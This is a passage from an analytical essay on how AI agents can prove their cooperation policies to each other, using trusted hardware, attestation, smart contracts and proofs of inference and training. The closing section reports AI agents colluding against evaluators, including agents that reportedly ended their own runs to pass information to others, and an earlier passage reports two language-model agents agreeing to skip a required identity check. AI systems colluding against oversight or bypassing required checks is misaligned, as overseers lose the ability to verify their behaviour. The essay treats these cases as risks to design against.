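If only the agent controls the signing key, the deployer can't sign a defection but can still prevent cooperation. If the partner has shipped its goods and the agent's next move should be a payment, the deployer can switch off the machine and keep the money, leaving the partner with a payoff of 0, just as if the agent had defected.

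A smart contract can remove this option if it holds what the agent is supposed to hand over. Suppose the partner will supply digital tokens in ten instalments, each for a fixed payment. The deployer puts all ten payments into a contract whose code contains the policy. When an instalment arrives, the contract records it and releases the payment in the same transaction. The contract receives the partner's move directly, so the deployer can't misreport it, and the many computers that maintain the blockchain all store the contract's memory, so the deployer can't roll it back. Because the contract makes the payment itself, no separate program has to carry out the decision.

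Running a neural network in a contract would be expensive, but the contract could check a short proof of inference instead. The deployer would have to supply the proof, so the contract should release the payment anyway if the deadline passes without one.

Deadlines create another risk, because the block producers who order a blockchain's transactions can also delay them. A deployer could bribe a producer to keep the partner's instalment out of the chain until the deadline has passed, and the contract would then treat the partner as having defected. The defence is to set deadlines long enough that the deployer would have to bribe many producers in a row. Sun and colleagues also consider agents that flood a network with traffic to block others' commitments.

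A contract also can't read data from outside its blockchain. If the partner delivers crates instead of tokens, someone has to report the delivery to the contract, and that report could be false.

### Second agents

The deployer can also leave the verified agent alone and act through another one.

The simplest second agent is a copy of the first. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, point out that Intel's SGX doesn't limit how many copies of a program the owner can start on one machine, and can't tell them apart. If one copy seals a secret key to disk, the others can read it. Suppose an agent has one hour of computing time to give, and its policy is to promise the hour to the first partner that helps. Two copies can each accept help from a different partner and promise the same hour, and both promises will carry valid signatures.

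Briongos and colleagues examined 72 applications designed for SGX and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including three that used counters to prevent rollback. A counter can reveal that a state is out of date, but it doesn't necessarily reveal that two copies are running. Their tool detects copies by how they compete for the processor's cache, with an accuracy score of up to 0.99 out of 1, but it finds only copies on the same machine. If an agent numbers all its moves in one sequence, its partners can catch a clone by comparing the moves they received, because two different moves with the same number and valid signatures prove that something is wrong.

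A deployer can also run a second agent under a different key, and unlike a copy of the verified agent, it can follow any policy. Suppose several companies share a computing cluster and cooperating means staying within a quota. One company's verified agent stays within its quota every day, while another agent the company has registered under a different name takes whatever capacity is left. Sun and colleagues note that software agents are more prone than people to such Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, and they consider identity checks an impractical defence. Requiring a deposit for every account makes extra identities more expensive but doesn't rule them out.

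The companies could instead apply the rule to everything a deployer takes through all its agents. They would then need to know which agents belong to each deployer, which no proof about a single program can show.

### Where the guarantee holds

The partner can test an arrangement by asking whether the deployer could cause the bad outcome without using the verified agent. If the deployer can't, the set of possible actions is closed, so a proof about the policy is also a proof about the outcome.

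| What cooperation means | What the deployer can do without the agent |
|---|---|
| Paying with tokens that a contract holds | Nothing with those tokens, apart from trying to delay messages |
| Staying within a quota on a service that accepts only signed requests | Register another agent, unless the operator limits each deployer to one |
| Not attacking the partner on social media | Post from another account |
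| Keeping the partner's data secret | Leak a copy, if the data ever existed outside the TEE |
| Delivering goods | Send poor goods or none |

The guarantee is strong for the tokens, and reasonable for the quota if the operator knows its customers and has no stake in the outcome. Secrecy is a borderline case. The deployer has no copy of the partner's data to leak if the partner encrypts it so that only the attested program can read it, and if that program reveals only the agreed results. But the policy cannot control what happens to the data once it has left the TEE.

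In the other cases, the proof covers only one of the deployer's ways to cheat. Let u be the probability that a deployer with a perfectly verified tit-for-tat agent harms the partner in another way. A partner who moves first needs at least a 1/3 chance of getting cooperation in return, so it should defect when u is above 2/3, however good the proof is. To lower u, the partner needs something that binds the deployer itself, such as a legal contract or a deposit that the deployer loses if any of its agents causes the harm.

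## How long the commitment lasts: updates, learning and shutdown

A legal contract or a deposit can bind the deployer for as long as its terms run, but the proofs cover less time. An attestation report describes the program a processor had loaded when it signed the report, and a proof of inference covers a single move. A partner who expects to trade for a year also wants to know what will choose the moves next month. A deployer that proves what is running now can still run something else later, and a strategic commitment requires it to give up that option or pay for using it.

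### The gap between checking and using

Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy consumption, which the operator attests once a day. An attacker can install software that reports false readings, then restore the original program just before the check. Keeping the schedule secret doesn't help, because the false program can delete itself when it detects a request. A deployer could likewise load tit-for-tat for each report and replace it between reports.

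One remedy is a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed. The device includes that time in its signed report. If a report after round 50 shows no change since before round 1, the same program was in memory for all fifty rounds. The design is for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of memory, which is enough for a hand-written rule but not for a language model. The partner may also learn of a swap only after it has cooperated and got 0.

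Providing fresh evidence with every move narrows the gap. On Omega, the agent platform described earlier, attesting everything takes nearly 26 seconds per round, or about 43 minutes over 100 rounds. Bodea and colleagues therefore use differential attestation, which measures the unchanging parts once and reuses the results, reducing the attestation time for 100 rounds to about 46 seconds. But the reused measurements get older as the game goes on, and they assume that nobody compromises a component after the platform has validated it.

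A proof of inference leaves no such gap for the move it covers, because it verifies the calculation rather than the state of the machine. But the proof arrives with the move, and a partner who ships goods first has already shipped them by then. Checking every move can limit an undetected substitution to one round. Preventing it in that round too requires the deployer to have lost the ability to substitute another policy before the partner ships.

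### Replacing the policy

The most direct way to prevent later changes to the policy is to make the program unchangeable. In the simplest design in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022), the developer seals the code inside a TEE and can't alter it afterward. If the partner accepts only moves signed with a key created by that program, it will reject moves from any replacement. A smart contract with no update function has a similar effect.

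Sealing a policy also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. Two tit-for-tat players who each misread one move in a hundred end up averaging 2.25 points per round. If either switched to generous tit-for-tat and forgave one defection in three, both would average more than 2.9. Over a thousand rounds, players who can't switch because their policies are sealed each lose more than 600 points, while the last-round betrayal that sealing prevents would reduce the partner's score by 3. Over ten rounds, each player loses less than half a point to misreadings, so sealing the policy makes more sense for short relationships.

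### Upgrade keys

Many deployers will want to be able to fix their agents. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* describes a design in which the developer seals a general framework into the TEE together with a public key. The framework runs any update signed with the matching private key and records the update's digest in a log that the developer can't erase. An update doesn't change the framework's measurement, so a partner who checks only the measurement will miss it. Every signed move should therefore include the digest of the current policy.

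The log exposes a substitution but doesn't stop it. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018), a design for autonomous programs in TEEs, acknowledges that an upgrade path undermines the security of the whole system, but says one will probably be needed to fix bugs. It proposes that the first version require upgrades to have the consent of people beyond the usual administrator, such as senior managers. This gives a reciprocity partner little assurance if the managers all work for the deployer.

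The partner, or someone neutral, can hold one of the required keys instead. Later versions of the framework described in *Dstack* (2025) could suit this purpose. The framework has a smart contract control upgrades, and the contract can require several signatures. A version of the application that the contract hasn't approved can't access the application's data, whatever the administrator's privileges. If that data includes the agent's signing key, an unapproved policy can't make a valid move. Nous Research reports that TEE_HEE, the agent with its own social-media account, ran on this framework.

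*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a system that runs a version of a piece of software only if it appears on two lists of permitted versions, one from the software's supplier and one from the application that uses it. A deployer and its partner could each keep such a list. Either could then block a harmful change, but could also stop the agent by withdrawing approval.

A veto also gives the partner a reason to protect faults that benefit it. Suppose a bug makes the agent read every defection as cooperation. The partner can then defect for 5 points a round while the deployer gets 0, so it will refuse the repair. A notice period avoids this. If upgrades take effect twenty rounds after the deployer publishes them, the partner can inspect the new policy and leave if it objects. During those twenty rounds, the deployer could lose up to 60 points to the bug, compared with mutual cooperation.

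### Switching the agent off

A TEE doesn't guarantee that a program will keep running, and Bodea and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their guarantees. A deployer can therefore turn off the machine just before the agent pays for what the partner has delivered.

If a contract doesn't already hold the payment, a deposit can make an agent lose at least as much by staying silent as by defecting. Since the partner always notices a missing move, a deposit of slightly more than 2 points is enough in an ordinary round.

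An honest deployer can also lose that deposit if its machine fails. If the agent misses 1% of its deadlines, the deployer loses about 0.02 points per round on average. For a move on which defecting would gain 2,000 points, the expected loss rises to 20. A backup machine with the same failure rate reduces it to 0.2, if the two fail independently. The machines have to share one sequence of moves, or the deployer could use them as clones that make the same promise to different partners.

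Removing the off switch altogether would be dangerous, because the deployer needs some way to stop an agent that has begun giving away resources. The two sides can instead agree that the deployer may stop the agent from starting new rounds at any time, but that the contract will still settle any round in which the partner has already moved. Once the deployer stops a faulty agent, it can lose at most one more round's resources. The partner is guaranteed the promised reply to each move it makes, but not a particular number of rounds.

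### Policies that keep learning

A learning agent changes its own policy. Most neural networks learn by gradient steps, small adjustments to the weights meant to increase the agent's reward. Even a step too small to alter a single move changes the digest of the weights, so a commitment to the weights lapses at the first update.

The simplest solution is to freeze the weights. A frozen network can still adapt to its partner. The recurrent network that Weis and colleagues trained adapts through its running summary of the game, so its weights can stay the same for all 100 rounds. But a frozen network can't improve on what it learned in training.

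The deployer can instead commit to each new version before using it. Hashing is fast, so the partner does most of the work, inspecting the policy again after each update. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, describes a way to automate part of that inspection when the weights are secret. The deployer commits to the new weights, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the deployer proves the model's score on them. For a reciprocity policy, the inputs could be made-up histories, and the score could measure how strongly the policy favours cooperation.

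The estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, plus at least two minutes to commit to each new set of weights. These figures are sums of measurements of separate operations, not timings of a complete proof. The time doesn't depend on how many training steps came before, because the proof covers only the finished version's score on those tests.

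### Committing to the learning rule

A deployer that updates constantly can commit to the way its policy learns. Write each update as

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, hₜ, rₜ),

where θₜ is the current set of weights, hₜ is the data the agent learns from, rₜ is any randomness, and U is the learning rule. The partner inspects U and the starting weights. After each step, the deployer publishes the new digest and proves that the new weights follow from the old ones.

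Such proofs take a lot of computation because, as Allen and colleagues explain, training is long-running, often random and orders of magnitude more complex than inference. *zkLLMPoT* compiles published measurements for two systems, Kaizen and ZKAudit. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, ran two others: VeriDP, which proves that a training step followed a privacy-protecting procedure, and VeriLoRA, which proves steps that train a small adapter and leave the main model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also trains adapters, whose size depends on a number called the rank. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times can be compared only roughly.

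| System | What it trains | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| VeriDP | Network with about 102,000 parameters | 10.6 s |
| ZKAudit | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter of rank 8 or 16 | 16.8 s or 31.2 s |
| VeriLoRA | Adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 38–253 s |
| VeriLoRA | Adapter for a 13-billion-parameter model | 45–327 s |

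For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Proving a thousand updates at the slowest rate would take almost three days. Checking the proof can take the partner very little time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the proofs of 10,000 steps into one that a laptop checks in 132 milliseconds, although producing the 10,000 proofs would take about 47 hours at rank 8.

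Small reciprocity networks should need much less computation. The inner loop of Weis and colleagues' network has about half as many parameters as the network in the VeriDP test, which ran on a single processor thread. Learning from a 100-round game takes more calculation than the step that Xia and colleagues timed, so minutes per update may be a safer guess than seconds.

Xia and colleagues also discuss committing to every step and proving only a random sample. This works less well for updates than for moves, because one altered update can affect every later round. Suppose an altered update lets the agent gain 2 points from unnoticed defections in each of the next 100 rounds. If the partner checks 5% of updates, the deposit has to be 4,000 points, compared with 40 for a single dishonest move that gains 2 points.

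### What a proven learning rule leaves open

An update can be computed correctly and still teach the agent to defect. The deployer could set up an opponent that rewards betrayal, have the agent play it thousands of times, and honestly prove every training step. The rule therefore has to restrict the training data as well, for example to games that known partners have signed. Sun and colleagues argue that when cooperation depends on how agents were trained, an agent's opponents need a credible commitment to its training process before they interact with it. They warn that a go-between who supplies the proof could collude with an agent to manipulate the training.

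Proving the update rule U also exposes the deployer to manipulation. A LOLA agent chooses its moves partly for their effect on its opponent's next learning step. If it knows U and the opponent's current weights, it can compute that step for any data it might supply, and steer the opponent towards a policy that benefits the LOLA agent.

A limit built into U helps with both problems. After each step, the rule could raise the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation to at least 0.99 if it has fallen lower. The partner can then rely on that minimum without following the rest of the learning, and no training data can bring the probability below it.

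For a five-number policy, this takes one line of code. A neural network has no single weight to limit, so the deployer would need a wrapper or a new proof for each version. *Certified but Private* (2026) gives an idea of how long a proof might take. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, proving a guarantee took 45 seconds with three layers of 20 units and 107 seconds with three layers of 1,024.

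### Engineered and learned rules

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that attesting a program amounts to attesting its behaviour when the code is fixed and runs deterministically. They say this fails for AI agents, whose actions emerge from reasoning that nobody can fully specify in advance. For reciprocity policies, whether a partner can work out the replies by reading the policy matters more in practice than determinism. A partner can read tit-for-tat and know its reply to every history, but it can only sample the replies of a frozen network, even though that network is also deterministic when its random numbers are fixed.

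That difference grows with the length of the relationship. The parties need to write tit-for-tat into a contract only once, and anyone can recompute its moves without a proof. A large learned policy needs a compute-intensive proof for each move it makes in secret, and another for each update. It is also more likely to need updates, because its good behaviour may depend on the opponents it trained against, as it did for Weis and colleagues' agents.

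Engineered rules also go wrong, as the misreading example shows, but the repair there changes only one number, which the partner can read in a moment. Retraining a network can change every weight, which would force the partner to restart its inspection.

Even a learned agent benefits from some fixed code around it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two language-model agents agreed to skip an identity check in one direction, although their stated policy required it. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that such checks belong in deterministic software outside the model. The code that controls upgrades and signs moves belongs there too.

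An engineered rule loses much of its advantage if it depends on a learned component. Suppose two companies exchange data, and each runs a contract that sends good data if the last batch it received was good. A neural network judges whether each batch was good. The rule can stay unchanged for years while the kinds of data change and the classifier makes more mistakes. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, cooperation between two tit-for-tat players falls to 68% in about ten rounds instead of fifty.

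Someone therefore has to update the classifier, and whoever does so controls how the rule is applied. A deployer could install a version that labels the partner's good batches as bad, and the contract would retaliate without any change to the rule. The digest therefore has to cover the classifier as well as the rule, and classifier upgrades need the same restrictions as rule upgrades. Before a new version takes effect, a neutral auditor could choose batches of known quality and require the deployer to prove how many the committed classifier judges correctly.

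## Two agents proving their rules to each other

When the partner is also a software agent, it has its own policy to prove, so each side is both deployer and partner. Two one-way proofs don't automatically make a mutual proof, because one of them has to come first.

If side A goes first and proves to side B that A's agent will always cooperate, B's agent can defect and get 5 points while A gets 0. A conditional rule protects A from that, but B can sometimes still exploit it. For example, if A's agent plays tit-for-tat but forgives half of all defections, B can read this rule and write an agent that defects every other round. B then averages 3.25 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, and A averages 2. If B had fixed its policy before reading A's, it would have had to guess A's rule.

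### A four-step protocol

The two sides can reduce this advantage by proving their policies in stages:

1. Each side sends a salted digest of its complete policy.
2. Each side opens its digest, or proves in zero knowledge that the hidden policy has an agreed property, such as never defecting first.
3. Each machine sends an attestation report showing that it runs the committed policy and holds the key that will sign the moves. Each agent checks the other's report.
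4. The agents play.

Both policies defect if anything is missing or wrong. (The programs can't contain each other's digests, because each digest would then depend on the other. Each program has to take the other's digest as an input and include it in its report.)

In a one-round game, each side gets 3 points if they finish the protocol and 1 point under the default. An agent that quits at step 1 therefore loses 2 points and gains nothing, since a salted digest reveals nothing about the policy.

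At step 2, the agent that opens second, say B, can read A's policy and then refuse to open its own. B can't open its digest to a different policy, so refusing would only lose it points in this game. But it could blame a crash, start again with a digest of the agent that defects every other round, and gain 25 points over 100 rounds. To deter this, a deposit that B loses if it fails to open has to be worth more than 25 points. A can also use a policy that is safe to show, such as one that forgives no more than a third of defections. Committing first doesn't stop B from submitting a program that reads A's policy and works out the best reply, but A's program can also read B's, as in program equilibrium.

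Cryptographers have faced the same problem in secure computation, where several parties compute a joint result from secret inputs. Gordon (2010), in *On Fairness in Secure Computation*, explains that results from the 1980s guarantee essentially every desired security property except fairness, which requires that nobody gets the output unless everybody does. One partial remedy is to release the result gradually. On his blog, David Wong describes a protocol for comparing two secret values in which a party that quits is at most one bit ahead. The other party then needs at most twice as long to work out the rest by brute force, but this limit offers little protection if the quitter has much faster computers.

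At step 3, A can safely attest first, because its agent won't cooperate until it has checked B's report. The danger is that, after both have sent their reports but before the agents move, A's deployer blocks B's report from reaching A's agent. B's agent has A's report, so it cooperates. A's agent hasn't received B's report, so it defects, as its proven policy requires. A gets 5 and B gets 0. Asking for confirmations doesn't help, because some message has to be last, and a deployer can block that one instead.

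The agents can avoid this problem by hiding which message is last. They exchange confirmations over an encrypted channel, and secret random numbers give each exchange a 1 in 10 chance of being the one that counts. An agent cooperates only if it receives the confirmation in that exchange. A deployer that cuts the connection has a 10% chance of choosing the right moment and gaining 2 points. It has a 90% chance of cutting too early, which leaves both sides with 1 point, a loss of 2 for the deployer. On average it loses 1.6 points. With these payoffs, cutting the connection loses points on average whenever the chance for each exchange is below one half.

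This works only if the deployers can't read their own agents' memory. If the stakes are digital tokens, a smart contract that settles both moves in one transaction is simpler. If they are goods, the two sides can trade in small instalments, so that a side that quits gains only one instalment.

### Building a new agent together

The two sides could also build a new agent together instead of proving what their existing ones run. Wei Dai suggested this for AI systems in *trade or merge?*, a 2008 post to the SL4 mailing list. He argued that systems that trade must keep spending resources on dealing with each other, whereas systems that merge need to check only once, during construction, that the new system will pursue the goal they agreed on. He thought this was much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

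A simple game shows how this could work. A trusted construction service takes a program from each side and builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each side can then hand its resources to the machine built from its program. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if both sides have handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both then hand over their resources, they get 3 each. A side that submits a different program or keeps its resources faces defection and gets at most 1.

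For two companies, this would resemble setting up a joint venture. They would compile the agreed code together, load it on a machine that neither controls, and transfer the necessary accounts to keys created on that machine. One agent would then make both moves, so there would be no last message to block. The companies would also need only an ordinary proof about a single program that both could inspect. Neither has to fear transferring first if the new agent is written to act as that company's old agent would until the other company transfers too.

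(Each side could instead rebuild its own agent while the other watches. That needs much the same technology, but the two new agents would still have to cope with blocked messages.)

However, the old agents may survive. B can hand over its accounts but keep a copy of its old agent, or a second agent that A never knew about. A can't prove that no copy exists anywhere.

A doesn't have to, as long as the copies have no resources left to act with. A bank or a blockchain can confirm that B has handed over its money. But B can give the new agent data or the ability to attack A without losing either, so joint construction is convincing only for resources that two agents can't hold at once.

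Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one, which is more ambitious than a joint venture. A few posts later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) observed that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may be unable to agree on a rational merged AI, though they could agree on an irrational one. Two companies that pool resources for a single deal can mostly avoid this problem, since they only have to agree on a policy for that deal, not on everything they want.

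### Disclosing secrets only to a bound partner

Knowing each other's rules may not be enough when the sides have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

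For example, suppose the territory is worth 100 points and each side loses 10 by going to war. A strong country 2 wins 70% of wars, so it refuses any offer below 60, while a weak one wins 30% and refuses any offer below 20. If both types are equally likely, country 1 does best to offer 20. That gets it 50 points on average, compared with 40 from offering 60, which both types would accept. But half the time, the low offer leads to a war that wastes 20 points in total.

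Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong country 2 would also gain nothing from the inspection, since country 1 would raise its offer only to 60, which is what fighting is worth to country 2.

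In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side submits a commitment device that determines what that side discloses and how it acts, based on the other side's device. Country 2 could submit a device that admits the inspectors only if country 1's device rules out an attack on the weak point and gives 65 points to a strong country 2 or 25 to a weak one. Country 2 then gets 5 more points whether it is strong or weak, and country 1 averages 55 instead of 50.

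They prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player, whatever its private information, gets at least as much as it could secure for itself while the others punished it and told it nothing. These outcomes include efficient ones, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The devices disclose their players' private information and cooperate if all the others match the agreed design. Otherwise, they punish the player that deviated and withhold that information from it.

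The result depends on three strong assumptions: the devices are binding, the players share a source of random numbers, and disclosures are verifiable, so that a weak country can't pass for a strong one. An earlier model by Forges had no verifiable disclosure, so it had to exclude any outcome that would tempt a player to lie about its type.

The ability to disclose is not always enough by itself, even though a country that stays silent may look weak. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives examples where voluntary disclosure fails and conditional disclosure succeeds.

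To avoid requiring an exact match, DiGiovanni and Clifton also extended Oesterheld's simulation program to games with private information. The program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which makes it slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is ū, a deviator can gain at most ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), or about 0.1 points when ū is 5 and ε is 1%. The program also can't detect how deep in a chain of simulations it is. A program that could detect that it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

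They acknowledge that their model doesn't show that the shared code governs an agent's behaviour. Sharing the code may also reveal the private information before any device has decided to disclose it. One suggestion is a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other's full code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. A TEE could serve as the box, but TEEs have weaknesses when one of the parties owns the machine. Neural networks add a further difficulty because a commitment may be implicit in the weights, and agents from different developers may not be able to recognise each other's commitments.

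### The advantage of proving first

Better proof of an agent's policy makes cooperation easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the useful commitment is a promise to reciprocate. But the same tools can also make an unfair demand credible.

Suppose A and B can share 10 points if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. Without commitments, they might settle on 5 each. Now A proves that its agent will accept nothing less than 9. B can take 1 point or get 0, so it takes the 1.

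B can do the same to A, and then both have a reason to hurry. If each rushes out a proof before seeing the other's, the demands add up to 18 and both get nothing. Let x be the probability that each side rushes. Rushing is worth 9(1 − x) on average, while waiting for a fair agreement is worth x + 5(1 − x). These are equal when x is 0.8. In that equilibrium the two sides clash 64% of the time and average 1.8 points each, much less than the 5 they could have had if neither was able to prove anything. (There are also equilibria in which one side always rushes and the other always gives in.)

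One defence is for B to refuse to look at the proof. An unfair demand works only if B knows about it, so a B that can't receive proofs is a poor target. The two sides can build this defence into the method of proof. For example, a trusted device could take a file from each side and confirm a match only if the files are identical and A's agent runs that file. B can use the device to confirm a fair rule that it has written down itself, but A can't use it to make B learn of an unfair one.

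Remote attestation is a little like this device, since B supplies the nonce. But A could instead use a public number, such as the digest of the latest block on a blockchain, and publish the report. Refusing to look also works only if A knows about the refusal before making its demand. Otherwise A commits to 9, B insists on 5 without knowing about A's commitment, and both get 0.

B can also look and refuse to yield. A commenter on a LessWrong post by MinibearRex argued that going first helps in such a game only if the second agent uses a terrible method of making decisions, such as one based on causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. Once A has bound itself, accepting causes B to get 1 instead of 0, so an agent that reasons this way accepts, and A can count on that.

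B doesn't have to refuse every time. If it accepts a 9–1 split with probability 1/2, demanding one gets A 4.5 points on average, less than the 5 from a fair split. Any acceptance probability below 5/9 makes the fair split better for A.

I think this is the better of the two replies, but it doesn't remove the race. A has to believe that B will refuse, even though B will lose a point by refusing. So B needs a credible commitment too, ideally before A makes its own. Exchanging digests first helps because each side fixes its policy without seeing the other's, so neither gains by moving first. It doesn't help if A published its proof before B agreed to the exchange.

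### Threats and collusion

Proof can help extortionists in the same way. Suppose a criminal gang has encrypted files worth 10 points to their owner and demands 6 to restore them. If the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the gang will keep its word, the expected value of paying is 5 points, so the owner refuses. If the gang can prove that a program will release the key on payment, the owner will pay 6 to recover files worth 10.

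A provable threat can also be hard to call off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. The more automatic such a system is, the better it deters, and the worse the consequences of a false alarm. Letting a person cancel the threat makes it safer, but the other side may then gamble that the person will back down. A mistaken punishment may be tolerable if a reciprocity policy withholds only one round's cooperation. It makes sense to limit automatic punishments to that size and keep people in charge of anything much larger.

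Cooperation between two agents can also harm people outside the deal. If two sellers treat a high price as cooperation and undercutting as defection, tit-for-tat tends to produce a cartel. Each seller's temptation to secretly undercut the other normally gives customers some protection, and the sellers remove that temptation when they prove their rules to each other.

Duclaux and colleagues have the same worry about AI oversight. Some safety methods rely on AI systems criticising or checking each other. If each system is tempted to report the other, agreeing to keep quiet is mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. These reports are evidence that agents can work together against an evaluator, but not that they need proofs of each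 other's policies to do it.

In their partial-transparency experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, so they suggest treating how much agents can learn about each other as a design choice. For example, an overseer could deny its agents the means to prove their policies to each other. That is harder in an open market, where the same proofs support honest trade. A competition authority could instead require sellers to disclose their pricing agents' policies to it. A policy that sellers prove to each other to sustain a cartel would then also be evidence against them, provided the authority sees the policy itself and not just a zero-knowledge proof about it.
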